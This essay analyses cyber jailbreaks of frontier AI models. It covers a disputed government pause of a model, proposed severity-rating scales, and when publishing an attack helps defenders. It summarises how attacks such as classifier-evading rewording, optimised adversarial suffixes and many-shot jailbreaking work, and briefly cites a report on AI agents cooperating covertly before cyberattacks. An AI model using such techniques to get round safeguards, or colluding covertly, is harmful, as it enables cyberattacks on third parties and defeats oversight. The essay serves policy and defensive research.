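The administration said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak, and made much of the rest of its case through unnamed sources. An official told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

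There is a reasonable argument for the order. Fable's safeguards were the only barrier between the public and a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release without them. If rewording a request was enough to get past them once, officials had grounds to worry about what else might get through. A temporary pause in access could prevent attacks that can't be undone. However, the letter to Anthropic contained no technical details, so nobody, including the company, could check the government's reasoning. The order also cut off defenders who were using the models to find and repair flaws.

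Anthropic's main reply was that the jailbreak gave no uplift. It repeated the tests in Amazon's report with other models and found that many less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, new releases by all the leading developers would essentially halt.

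This is strong evidence that the results in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the technique could do. A test that every model passes can't reveal differences between them, and known or planted flaws may be much easier to find than the ones a serious attacker wants. A more informative test would use the same technique on code with hard, undiscovered flaws and compare the results with those of Mythos and weaker models. If the jailbroken Fable did no better than the weaker models, Anthropic's conclusion would hold more generally.

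Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that the researchers had bypassed a safeguard. Defenders need a model to find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and she argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. She also expected foreign and open-weight models, which US export controls can't reach, to match Fable and Mythos within months. She had seen the same problem before as a member of the US expert group that renegotiated the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. In 2013 the Arrangement's members added rules on "intrusion software" so broad that they also covered reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks.

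Her central point is convincing. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so a safeguard that permits repairing flaws but forbids searching for them will always be easy to get around. But Fable 5 did refuse one form of the request and accept another, which makes this a jailbreak in Anthropic's broad sense. The safeguard failed, but other models did the same task for anyone who asked.

Moussouris has said that Anthropic isn't paying her, according to an account Willison (2026) posted. The administration called her a "radical Democrat", which is irrelevant to her technical argument.

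### The safety margin and the fix

Anthropic's classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four categories. Anthropic gave examples of each in early July:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid
- high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits or finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find
- low-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find
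- benign use, such as debugging or installing security updates.

Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block everything in the first two categories and nothing in the last. They also block a large share of low-risk requests as part of the safety margin, which Anthropic made much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

The rarer harmful requests are, the more harmless requests a wide margin blocks for each harmful one it stops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 100,000 cybersecurity requests are harmful. A developer makes its classifier stricter, so that it catches 99 of the harmful requests instead of 95 but blocks 10% of the harmless ones instead of 2%. It now stops four more harmful requests and blocks about 8,000 more harmless ones, or about 2,000 for each. That may be a good trade if one of the four would have led to a hospital shutdown, and a bad one if a weaker model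 would have helped with all four anyway.

According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers reached only the margin. The company still trained the new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and said the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. It also said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

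The fix probably did not take much away from attackers, because blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The new classifier is more useful if the technique would also have worked on harder problems, because it then keeps those problems away from the stronger model. The fix also caused more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging, which is the damage to defence that Moussouris had predicted.

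A wide safety margin also makes a count of jailbreaks misleading. Getting the model to find the flaws in Amazon's test code counted as a jailbreak for Fable 5 but as ordinary use for GPT-5.5. The developer with the more cautious safeguards will therefore receive more jailbreak reports. If a government reacts to every report in the same way, developers have a reason to narrow their margins.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

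Developers can't expect to eliminate jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The existence of a jailbreak is therefore poor grounds for taking a model offline, and the decision has to depend on how severe the jailbreak is.

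Anthropic began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. The draft has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). The rater first scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
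|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Produces expert-level output or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

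The capability gain axis measures uplift. It concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns expertise in handling language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. An unreliable jailbreak scores lower on capability gain if the attacker needs expert knowledge to tell good answers from bad ones.

The rating then proceeds in three steps:

1. If capability gain is zero, stop. The jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.
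2. Otherwise add the four scores, and read the provisional level from a table.
3. Raise the level if the total understates the danger. Nobody may lower it.

Anthropic suggests raising a jailbreak's severity level if a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new and critical vulnerability in widely used software, if the weakness will take a long time to repair, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with other known problems. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and getting a model to produce an attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

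#### Does adding the scores make sense?

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding points can fit this intention if the points work like logarithms, because adding logarithms multiplies the underlying numbers. For example, if one more point for breadth means three times as many tasks, and one more for discoverability means three times as many people who can find the technique, then a jailbreak with one more point on each is nine times as dangerous.

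This works only if a point is worth about the same on every axis, and there is little evidence on how much danger each point represents. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that barely improves on existing tools but is very broad, easy to use and public scores 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. One that greatly speeds up experts on many tasks but takes skill to use and is secret scores 4 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 9. The first might be worse, since far more people can use it. If it isn't, nobody can correct the mistake, because the rules don't allow a level to be lowered.

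The scale may also undervalue help for novices. Suppose 100 skilled attackers each succeed 10% of the time without the model, making 10 successful attacks. A jailbreak that doubles their success rate adds 10 more. Another jailbreak doesn't help them but raises the success rate of 1,000 novices from zero to 2%, which adds 20. The novices would probably choose easier and less important targets, so their attacks might do less damage in total. Still, a jailbreak that helps only novices scores lower for capability gain, and the other axes only partly make up for this.

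#### Would it have settled the Fable 5 dispute?

Based only on the results in Amazon's report, the jailbreak has zero capability gain and is rated CJS-0. An official who suspected that the technique would also work on harder code could justify a capability gain score of 1 or 2, and the jailbreak's level would then also depend on the other axes. The jailbreak would probably score high for ease of use, though turning its output into working scripts took several manual steps.

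So the two sides could have used the scale and still disagreed, but they would have known that they disagreed about capability gain, which they could test. On June 12 they were arguing instead about whether Anthropic was taking the matter seriously.

### A moving baseline

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show that a jailbreak's severity can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of Java programs used to record events. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers, and defenders around the world rushed to fix it after it became public in December 2021.

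If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have had a way into a vast number of systems that nobody knew to protect. If the technique found only this flaw, it would have scored zero for breadth, which would have held the total down. The person rating it could then have raised the level, since a new and critical flaw in widely used software is one of Anthropic's stated reasons for doing so. If someone used a jailbreak to get the same answer from a model today, the capability gain would be zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

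This is the right result for someone deciding how to respond to a jailbreak today. It also means that every rating needs a date, and that a jailbreak's severity can fall even if no one fixes it. For example, when one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's models become less severe.

It is less clear which tools belong in the baseline. Anthropic counts publicly deployed resources comparable to scanners and public exploit frameworks, and in its June proposal it also counts weaker AI models. Neither description makes clear whether a rival's model counts if someone has to jailbreak it first. Going by FAR.AI's price list, someone could break Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards for about $200. If the baseline includes a jailbroken Grok, a jailbreak of a slightly better model gives almost no uplift. But if ten companies had equally capable and equally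 breakable models, each could say that a jailbreak of its own model made no difference because attackers could use the other nine, even though all ten together made attacks much easier.

A similar problem arises if each new model is only a little more capable than the last, because every jailbreak may then score low for capability gain. After ten such models, attackers could be far more capable than they were at the start, even though no single jailbreak was rated severe.

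### Other scales

CNAS proposed a different set of four axes on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. Universality is the range of requests that a jailbreak works on, from a single prompt to many unrelated domains. Depth is whether it lasts through one exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Unlocks are the dangerous things the model then provides, rated by how harmful they are and whether they were already available. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

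Unlocks and universality correspond roughly to Anthropic's capability gain and breadth, and diffusion combines parts of its other two axes. The CJS scale has no counterpart to depth, which is a gap because a jailbreak that produces one forbidden answer is much less useful for a cyberattack than one that keeps working while the model spends hours exploring a network. Depth can also change quickly. According to CNAS's summary of Anthropic's safety report on Fable 5, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. A rating based only on the single-exchange version would have missed most of the danger.

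CNAS proposes that the government match its response to an overall assessment of the jailbreak, without adding up the axes. Responses range from fixing the one jailbreak to limiting access to verified users or cutting off public access. This avoids false precision but leaves more room for two officials to reach different conclusions from the same facts. The CNAS axes cover any kind of misuse, while Anthropic designed the CJS scale only for cybersecurity.

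In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, proposed its own rating system modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. These factors closely resemble Anthropic's first three axes, which suggests developers are converging on the same criteria. Ferreira's summary doesn't list discoverability as a separate factor. Leaving it out would make a rating depend less on what people have done with the jailbreak since finding it.

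0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, an older scheme from a bug bounty programme for generative AI, rates a jailbreak as more severe when it works on more models from more companies. Anthropic treats other models in almost the opposite way, since a jailbreak scores lower on the CJS scale if other models can already do the same thing. The CJS scale measures breadth by tasks rather than models. 0DIN's scheme also considers how easily an attacker can adapt the technique to new purposes.

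Both approaches can be right, because coordinators and companies need different information. A technique that breaks ten companies' safeguards needs ten repairs, so a coordinator should treat it as urgent. Each company wants to know how much harm its own repair would prevent.

### Would two experts give the same score?

Capability gain is probably the hardest axis to score consistently, because the expert has to judge what attackers could have done without the model. Labellers for the MLCommons benchmark had similar trouble agreeing on whether an answer enabled harm.

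Small disagreements can also add up. Suppose two experts rate the same jailbreak, and each one's score on each axis varies randomly around the right value with a standard deviation of 0.7. Their totals will then differ by a typical amount of

√(2 × 4 × 0.7²) ≈ 2 points

If each severity level covers four points, the experts will choose different levels nearly 40% of the time. These numbers are also invented, and experts trained on the same examples would probably agree more often. But each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below, so a difference of one level could easily change the response. The disagreement matters most when one expert scores capability gain as 0 and the other scores it as 1, because an expert who gives a 0 ignores everything else about the jailbreak.

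The history of CVSS also suggests that severity is only part of risk. Resilient Cyber describes research in which choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. A severity score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The US government recently stopped basing its agencies' repair deadlines on CVSS and adopted a decision procedure that accounts for more context.

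A jailbreak's severity also depends on how the model is used. A technique that may get an embarrassing answer from a customer service chatbot could be disastrous against a model that controls a company's servers. Resilient Cyber expects most organisations to skip adjusting a general score to their own circumstances, as they did with CVSS.

Unlike people who rate software flaws, developers of hosted models can search their own records to see whether anyone is using a jailbreak. Anthropic began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose. Evidence of real use would improve a severity score, but only the developer has it.

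### Who does the scoring?

A company that rates jailbreaks of its own models benefits from low scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers dispute the severity of reports, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act on any particular finding. They say this happens even to FAR.AI, Gleave's organisation, which tests models for many developers before release. The rule against lowering a CJS level offers only limited protection because it applies after someone has scored the four axes.

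Resilient Cyber would prefer that an independent standards body take over the work. Its first choice is OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security risks, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The writer discloses being a founding member of that project. The other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so the move would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it. It might still prevent what the writer fears most, which is every company and regulator using a different scale.

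Governments don't have the same commercial interest, but the June order shows the danger of leaving the decision to officials who don't explain their criteria. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. Another person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of the most advanced models but chose not to publish it. Officials may have security reasons for keeping it secret, but without seeing the criteria, developers can't tell which kind of jailbreak would lead to another shutdown.

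Whoever reports a jailbreak may have interests too. Amazon was Anthropic's investor, a seller of its models and the source of the report, and it is now helping to write the scale. Its researchers may have been right, but a partner's credibility is a poor substitute for having someone else repeat the attack and try it on other models. Anthropic did this after the order, and CNAS wants a government body to do it before officials choose a response.

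Anthropic has said that once it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, it will immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations. It has also opened a programme for outsiders to submit potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. These commitments are useful, but Anthropic still decides which reports belong in the most severe class.

### Publication changes the score

Discoverability differs from the other axes because the finder can change it. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores zero. Posting the method online raises the score to the maximum, even though the technique, the model and the potential harm stay the same. If the maximum is four points and each severity level covers four points, publication raises the jailbreak's severity by one level.

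Rating a jailbreak as more severe when it is public is a reasonable way to describe immediate danger, because more people can use it. But if developers use the same rating to decide which reports to fix first, a researcher who reports privately gets a lower score and perhaps a slower response, while one who publishes gets the developer's attention. Developers can also blame the researcher for the higher severity, even if they had ignored an earlier private report.

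Giving a confidential report a score of zero also means assuming that nobody else has found the technique. The finder usually can't know whether an attacker has already discovered it. If a competent red-teamer could find the technique in a few hours, it is safer to assume that someone else has.

CVSS handles this better by scoring the lasting properties of a flaw separately from those that change over time, such as whether exploit code is circulating. A jailbreak scale could do the same, with one score for what the technique can do and a separate, dated score for how many people have access to it. A developer could use the first score to decide how much effort to put into a fix and the second to decide how quickly to make it. The finder would still have to decide whether to publish, and the harm from publishing depends on how soon the developer can respond and how many attackers would have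 found the technique anyway.

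## When does publishing an attack help defenders more than attackers?

Someone who finds a jailbreak can publish it at once, report it privately to the developer, or tell nobody. Software security researchers have faced the same choice with vulnerabilities for decades and have collected data on the consequences. Their findings apply to jailbreaks only where jailbreaks behave like software vulnerabilities, and the two differ in some important ways.

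### The arguments on each side

A developer can put off acting on a private report because its customers don't know there is a problem. Publication alerts those customers, and supporters of full disclosure see the resulting pressure on the developer as one of its main benefits. Publication also reaches people the finder would never think to contact. Other developers can check whether the attack works on their models, and outside researchers can look for a defence. A company that has built a product on the model can add its own filter or switch to another model, which it would have no reason to do if it didn't know about the flaw.

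Publishing the details of a jailbreak also lets other researchers check it. They can't do this properly from the attack success rate alone, because that rate depends heavily on the number of tries, the requests and the grader.

Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure of flaws in ordinary software helps defenders more than attackers. It also quotes the US government as saying that responsibly disclosing a new flaw is "clearly in the national interest" in the vast majority of cases. Both statements are about responsible disclosure, so neither supports posting a jailbreak online the day someone finds it.

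The main argument against publishing jailbreaks is that they are easy to copy. Many are just text, so using one may take no more skill than pasting it. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's 10-minute jailbreak used a technique that was already public.

People can also build new attacks from published ones. FAR.AI, for example, built its attacks mostly by combining published techniques. A developer that blocks a published attack may still face many variants of it. And if the developer can't fix the underlying flaw, publication helps attackers for as long as people use the model.

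Publishing an attack after a delay still brings most of the benefits. Other developers and researchers can learn from it a month later, after a fix. The exception is pressure on the developer to fix the flaw, which depends on publishing, or threatening to publish, before the fix exists.

### A small calculation

Suppose N0 attackers already have the jailbreak and publication would give it to N1 more. The developer fixes it Tp days after publication, Tr days after a private report, or Tn days from now if nobody tells. If every attacker does the same amount of harm each day until the fix, misuse in attacker-days is

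publish at once: (N0 + N1) × Tp

report privately: N0 × Tr

tell nobody: N0 × Tn

The table shows two cases with invented numbers. In both, a fix takes 3 days after the attack is published and 365 days if nobody discloses it. Publication adds 200 attackers in the first case and 100 in the second.

| What the finder does | 5 attackers have it, and the developer fixes it 30 days after a private report | 50 attackers have it, and the developer ignores private reports for 120 days |
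|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | 205 × 3 = 615 | 150 × 3 = 450 |
| Reports privately | 5 × 30 = 150 | 50 × 120 = 6,000 |
| Reports privately, then publishes after 45 days if there is no fix | 150 | 50 × 45 + 150 × 3 = 2,700 |
| Tells nobody | 5 × 365 = 1,825 | 50 × 365 = 18,250 |

Private reporting is best in the first case and publishing at once is best in the second. In general, publishing at once leads to less misuse than private reporting when

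1 + N1/N0 < Tr/Tp

The left side is the factor by which publication multiplies the number of attackers, and the right side is the factor by which it speeds up the fix. In the first case, publication produces 41 times as many attackers and a fix 10 times as fast, so it does more harm than good. In the second, it produces 3 times as many attackers and a fix 40 times as fast. Publishing at once would be the better choice in the first case only if the developer took more than 123 days to fix a privately reported attack.

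A private report with a deadline is never worse than an open-ended one in these two cases, and it avoids the worst result of waiting for a developer who does nothing. This makes it attractive to a finder who doesn't know which kind of developer will receive the report.

If nobody else has the jailbreak, N0 is zero and publishing can only add misuse. But the number of attackers may grow while the finder waits to publish. If one more attacker discovers the jailbreak every ten days, these new attackers add about 45 attacker-days over a 30-day wait and about 6,700 over a year. Short embargoes are therefore much safer than long ones, even when hardly anyone has the jailbreak at the start.

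### When the fix is partial or impossible

The calculation assumes that a fix ends all misuse, but even a very good one, such as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, may not. If the fix is incomplete, publishing can do harm even after it arrives. Suppose that in the first case, 1% of the misuse continues after the fix until the developer retires the model at the end of the year. If the finder reports privately and never publishes, the total rises from 150 to about 167. If the finder publishes on day 30, when the fix arrives, the total is about 837, because 205 attackers can now use what still works.

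Neither publication nor a private report changes how long downloaded copies of an open-weight model stay vulnerable, so Tr/Tp is 1. If publication adds even one attacker, the left side of the condition exceeds 1 and publishing increases misuse of those copies. With 5 existing attackers, 200 more from publication and a year of use, publishing leads to 74,825 attacker-days, compared with 1,825 for saying nothing.

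This probably overstates the harm, because a published jailbreak adds only attackers who couldn't train the refusals away themselves or wouldn't bother. A private report to the developer also won't reach every defender. A company that uses the model in a customer service product can put a filter in front of its own copy, but the finder and the developer may not know that the company exists. The company needs to know that the model is vulnerable and what kind of attack to expect. A finder can publish that information without the prompt.

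### How many attackers already have it?

In software, the evidence on N0 mostly concerns rediscovery, which happens when a second person finds the same flaw independently. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a workshop paper from 2004, argued that this may be so rare that even private reporting does more harm than good. When a vendor releases a patch, attackers learn that there was a flaw, and many users are slow to install the patch. Telling the vendor therefore leads to a certain amount of harm, C_public. Saying nothing leads to harm only if an attacker finds the flaw too, which happens with probability p. The attacker then does some further harm in secret, C_private, before the flaw becomes public anyway. Telling the vendor reduces the expected harm only if

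p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

If the secret attacks would do a tenth as much harm as the public ones, p has to be above 91%.

Rescorla estimated p by asking whether software runs out of flaws. The fewer flaws a program has, the more often two people searching it will find the same one. He examined 1,391 flaws in widely used programs and found little sign that the rate of discovery fell as the software aged. On the most favourable reading of the data, half the flaws come to light in about two and a half years.

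If somebody will eventually find nearly every flaw, the case for disclosure is stronger. Rescorla answered that harm counts for less the later it happens, as economists usually assume. When future harm is discounted by 3% to 12% a year, disclosure is worthwhile in his model only if discovery by an attacker would be at least 12% to 52% more harmful than disclosure.

A critic on a mailing list objected that, in his experience, people who look for bugs tend to find the same ones. Rescorla (2004) replied that the question was open and needed more study.

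In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment examined how often different people independently find the same flaw. Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004 credited outside finders for 182 flaws. For 14 of them (7.7%), at least two people had independently reported the flaw before the patch came out. This is probably an undercount, because it leaves out attackers and anyone who found the flaw but didn't report it. Ozment suggests that people find the same flaws partly because they use similar tools, and partly because many people look for other examples once someone discovers a new type of flaw.

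The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Most of Microsoft's patches took less than three months, and Rescorla's most favourable estimate implies a rediscovery rate of about 6% over three months. Ozment's figure is therefore evidence that rediscovery is not negligible, but it is far below 91%.

Better data also showed that software can run out of flaws, though slowly. *Milk or Wine*, by Ozment and Schechter, followed OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers make security a priority, for seven and a half years and traced 140 flaws back to the version that introduced them. Of the flaws that were there from the start, people reported 58 in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. The median time to find one was still at least 2.6 years, and by the end people had found an estimated 68% of them. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues,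 extended the study to 22 years, added nine years of the Firefox browser, and found that both programs became less vulnerable with age. None of these studies could measure how hard people were looking, so waning interest might explain part of the decline.

Rescorla's pessimism about private reporting mostly doesn't apply to hosted AI models. He assumes that patches reveal the flaw and that users install them late, but the developer of a hosted model can fix a flaw for everyone at once without announcing it. Rescorla notes that finding flaws might be worthwhile if vendors could fix them without disclosing them. So reporting a flaw in a hosted model privately is very likely better than staying silent, even if others are unlikely to find it.

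### How many attackers does publication add?

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, measured attacks on the same flaws before and after disclosure. They searched records that the security company Symantec had collected from 11 million Windows computers for malicious files that appeared before the flaws they exploited became public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously known were exploited that early.

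The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average and up to 30 months. Rescorla had cited an estimate that a secret flaw leaks after about a month, so private exploitation can last much longer than that argument assumed. However, attacks on 15 of the 18 flaws reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers.

After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, which is a rough proxy for 1 + N1/N0. At the low end, publishing immediately would reduce misuse if it more than halved the time to a fix. At the high end, if a private report led to a fix in 30 days, publishing would have to lead to one within 26 seconds to reduce misuse.

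There are good reasons not to take the upper figure literally. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, and antivirus companies are much better at finding an attack once they know about it. The figures also count attacks rather than attackers. Even so, it would take a very large measurement error to turn a typical increase into a small one.

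The effect of publication also depends on what the finder publishes. Rescorla cites research by Browne and colleagues showing that break-ins stay relatively rare while only a description of a flaw is public, and increase dramatically when someone releases a tool that exploits it. For a jailbreak, the equivalent of publishing only a description would be to publish the type of attack and the results but withhold the working prompt. This loses some of the scientific benefit, since others can't repeat the test exactly, but it probably prevents most copying.

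### Does publication lead to a faster fix?

Rescorla found no good data showing that embarrassment makes vendors produce more secure software. In *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) tested the narrower claim that publishing a flaw affects how quickly vendors patch it. According to Ozment, they found that immediate publication made vendors more likely to release a patch and quicker to do so. It also led to more attacks, so the overall effect could still be harmful.

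*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora and two colleagues, models how a body such as CERT/CC should handle disclosure. The coordinator sets a deadline and the vendor decides how fast to work, preferring to go slowly because speed is expensive. Ozment reports that the best policy in the model was a deadline shorter than the vendor would choose for itself, rather than immediate publication or permanent secrecy. This remained true when some users failed to install the patch.

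A second theoretical study that Ozment describes, by Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, found that the best deadline depends on how hard the flaw is to fix, how dangerous it is and who uses the software. It also found that when a flaw affects several vendors, no policy can guarantee that all of them will fix it. This is a problem for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, because publication may lead one company to fix the flaw quickly while exposing the others.

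AI developers may feel less commercial pressure than ordinary software vendors when attackers exploit a flaw in their product. An exploited flaw in ordinary software often harms the vendor's own customers, who can complain or leave, while a jailbreak mostly harms other people, such as the owners of a network the attacker breaks into. Pressure from a government can still be severe, as the Fable 5 order shows.

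Developers can also work only so fast. Anthropic took almost three weeks to get Fable 5 back online with a new classifier, even though it had every reason to hurry. If a fix takes 20 days after publication and 30 after a private report, Tr/Tp is only 1.5, and publishing immediately is better for defenders only if the number of attackers it adds is less than half the number who already have the jailbreak. The three days in the invented cases are realistic for blocking a particular prompt but probably not for blocking the technique.

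### Is AI research a different case?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned AI researchers against drawing conclusions about publication from software security. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but released in stages because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Both OpenAI and its critics argued by analogy with software flaws, and OpenAI called the staged release an experiment in responsible disclosure.

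Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. The attackers who gain most from publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. They correspond to N1 in the calculation. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether defenders already know about the problem, how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to distribute.

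Software does well on the last two points, since vendors can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it over the internet. Locks do badly; after a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys in 2003, building owners had no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up the master-key system. Nuclear engineering does even worse, because knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better bunkers.

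Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to defend against than software flaws, because it often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and nobody can patch that habit. Shevlane and Dafoe also doubted that detection would solve the problem. The team that built Grover, a generator of fake news articles, found that the articles that got past its detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector could train on many of them.

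They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only the effects on security, so the wider benefits of open science could still justify publication.

Some researchers who had released similar models opposed withholding GPT-2. Rowan Zellers, who worked on Grover, argued that attackers could easily build their own version and that defenders needed to study the threat. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, agreed that such models were dangerous but thought this was a reason to give more researchers access. Aaron Gokaslan and a fellow master's student rebuilt GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. Gokaslan also objected to the delay of several months because software embargoes often last only about a month.

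The rebuilt model is good evidence that the delay didn't stop capable people. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that many other attackers have less skill and computing power, and that they matter too. They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasons this way, everything gets published, so each should ask what rule the whole field should follow.

Jailbreaks of hosted models fit this argument only partly. One company can fix them centrally, as with a website, without anyone changing their social habits, so in that respect they are closer to software flaws than to cloned voices. But Shevlane and Dafoe also distinguish superficial weaknesses from those built into the fundamentals of a system, and jailbreaks are much closer to the second kind than most software bugs are. Shevlane and Dafoe also suggest that large technology companies would often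 discover a threat without outside help. This is less convincing for jailbreaks, because outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute keep finding universal ones.

### Which of these numbers exist for jailbreaks?

The time to a fix is the easiest quantity to measure, but there is little public data on it. The Fable 5 case gives one figure for a private report, but it isn't typical because the government had forced the model offline. Developers know when each report arrived and when they changed their safeguards, so they could publish these times. They could also measure how completely each fix works, as Anthropic did for its new classifier.

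Someone who finds a jailbreak can only guess how many attackers already have it. The developer of a hosted model can make a better estimate by searching its logs. Nobody can do this for copies of an open-weight model that run on private computers.

People can only guess how many attackers publication adds. Page views and downloads are poor evidence, since most readers are probably curious people, researchers or developers. It is also uncertain how long an unreported jailbreak would go unfixed, because the developer may catch it through monitoring or replace the model first. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 about three months after Fable 5, but some jailbreaks also work on a model's successors.

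Jailbreaks are easier to rediscover on some models than on others. Going by FAR.AI's results, someone who tried 50 random combinations of known techniques on Grok 4.5 would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one universal jailbreak. Publishing one more jailbreak of such a model adds little danger, but fixing it also achieves little, because attackers can switch to another. A working jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, where the same search found none, is probably much rarer, so publishing it would do more harm, but fixing it would also do more good.

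Without reliable numbers, a finder can still work out what would have to be true for publication to be the better choice. Rearranging the earlier condition, publishing at once beats private reporting only if

N0 > N1 × Tp / (Tr − Tp)

Suppose the finder expects publication to add 200 attackers and a private report to lead to a fix in 30 days. If publication would bring the fix in 3 days, publishing is better only if more than 22 attackers already have the jailbreak. If the fix would take 20 days even after publication, publishing is better only if more than 400 attackers already have it.

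## What happened after attacks were published or withheld?

Nobody has measured how many more people attack models because a jailbreak was published. But individual cases since 2023 show what the finders released, whom they warned and, for some attacks, whether the attack still worked a year later.

### Published with the code

In July 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues released the code for an automated attack with their paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The program adds a string of mostly meaningless text to a harmful request and uses the parameters of open-weight models to find changes to the string that make a harmful answer more likely. The strings often worked on hosted models too, including ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

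The team warned OpenAI, Google and Anthropic before publishing. That August, Will Knight reported in *Wired* that each company had blocked the strings in the paper, but none could block the method. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, sent the magazine new strings that worked on ChatGPT and Bard. Blocking the published strings helped little once anyone could run the code to produce more.

Zou and colleagues argued that full publication was justified because the technique was simple and any determined team would have found it. Defenders adopted the attack as a standard test for new defences, along with AdvBench, the list of harmful requests released with it. Running the code took some skill and a powerful graphics processor, so publishing it probably enabled fewer attackers than publishing a prompt that anyone can paste.

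### Published after a warning

Anthropic warned its competitors before it published many-shot jailbreaking in April 2024. This attack fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Anil, Durmus and colleagues found in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that the attack worked better as they added more exchanges. Training the model to refuse such prompts only increased the number of exchanges an attacker needed. Checking and altering the prompt before it reached the model worked much better, and in one case cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

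Before publishing the attack, Anthropic briefed other developers and some academics in confidence and added mitigations to its own service. It published because it wanted more people working on a fix and thought others would probably discover the attack soon. It also judged that models at the time weren't capable of catastrophic harm. This argument for openness becomes weaker as models improve.

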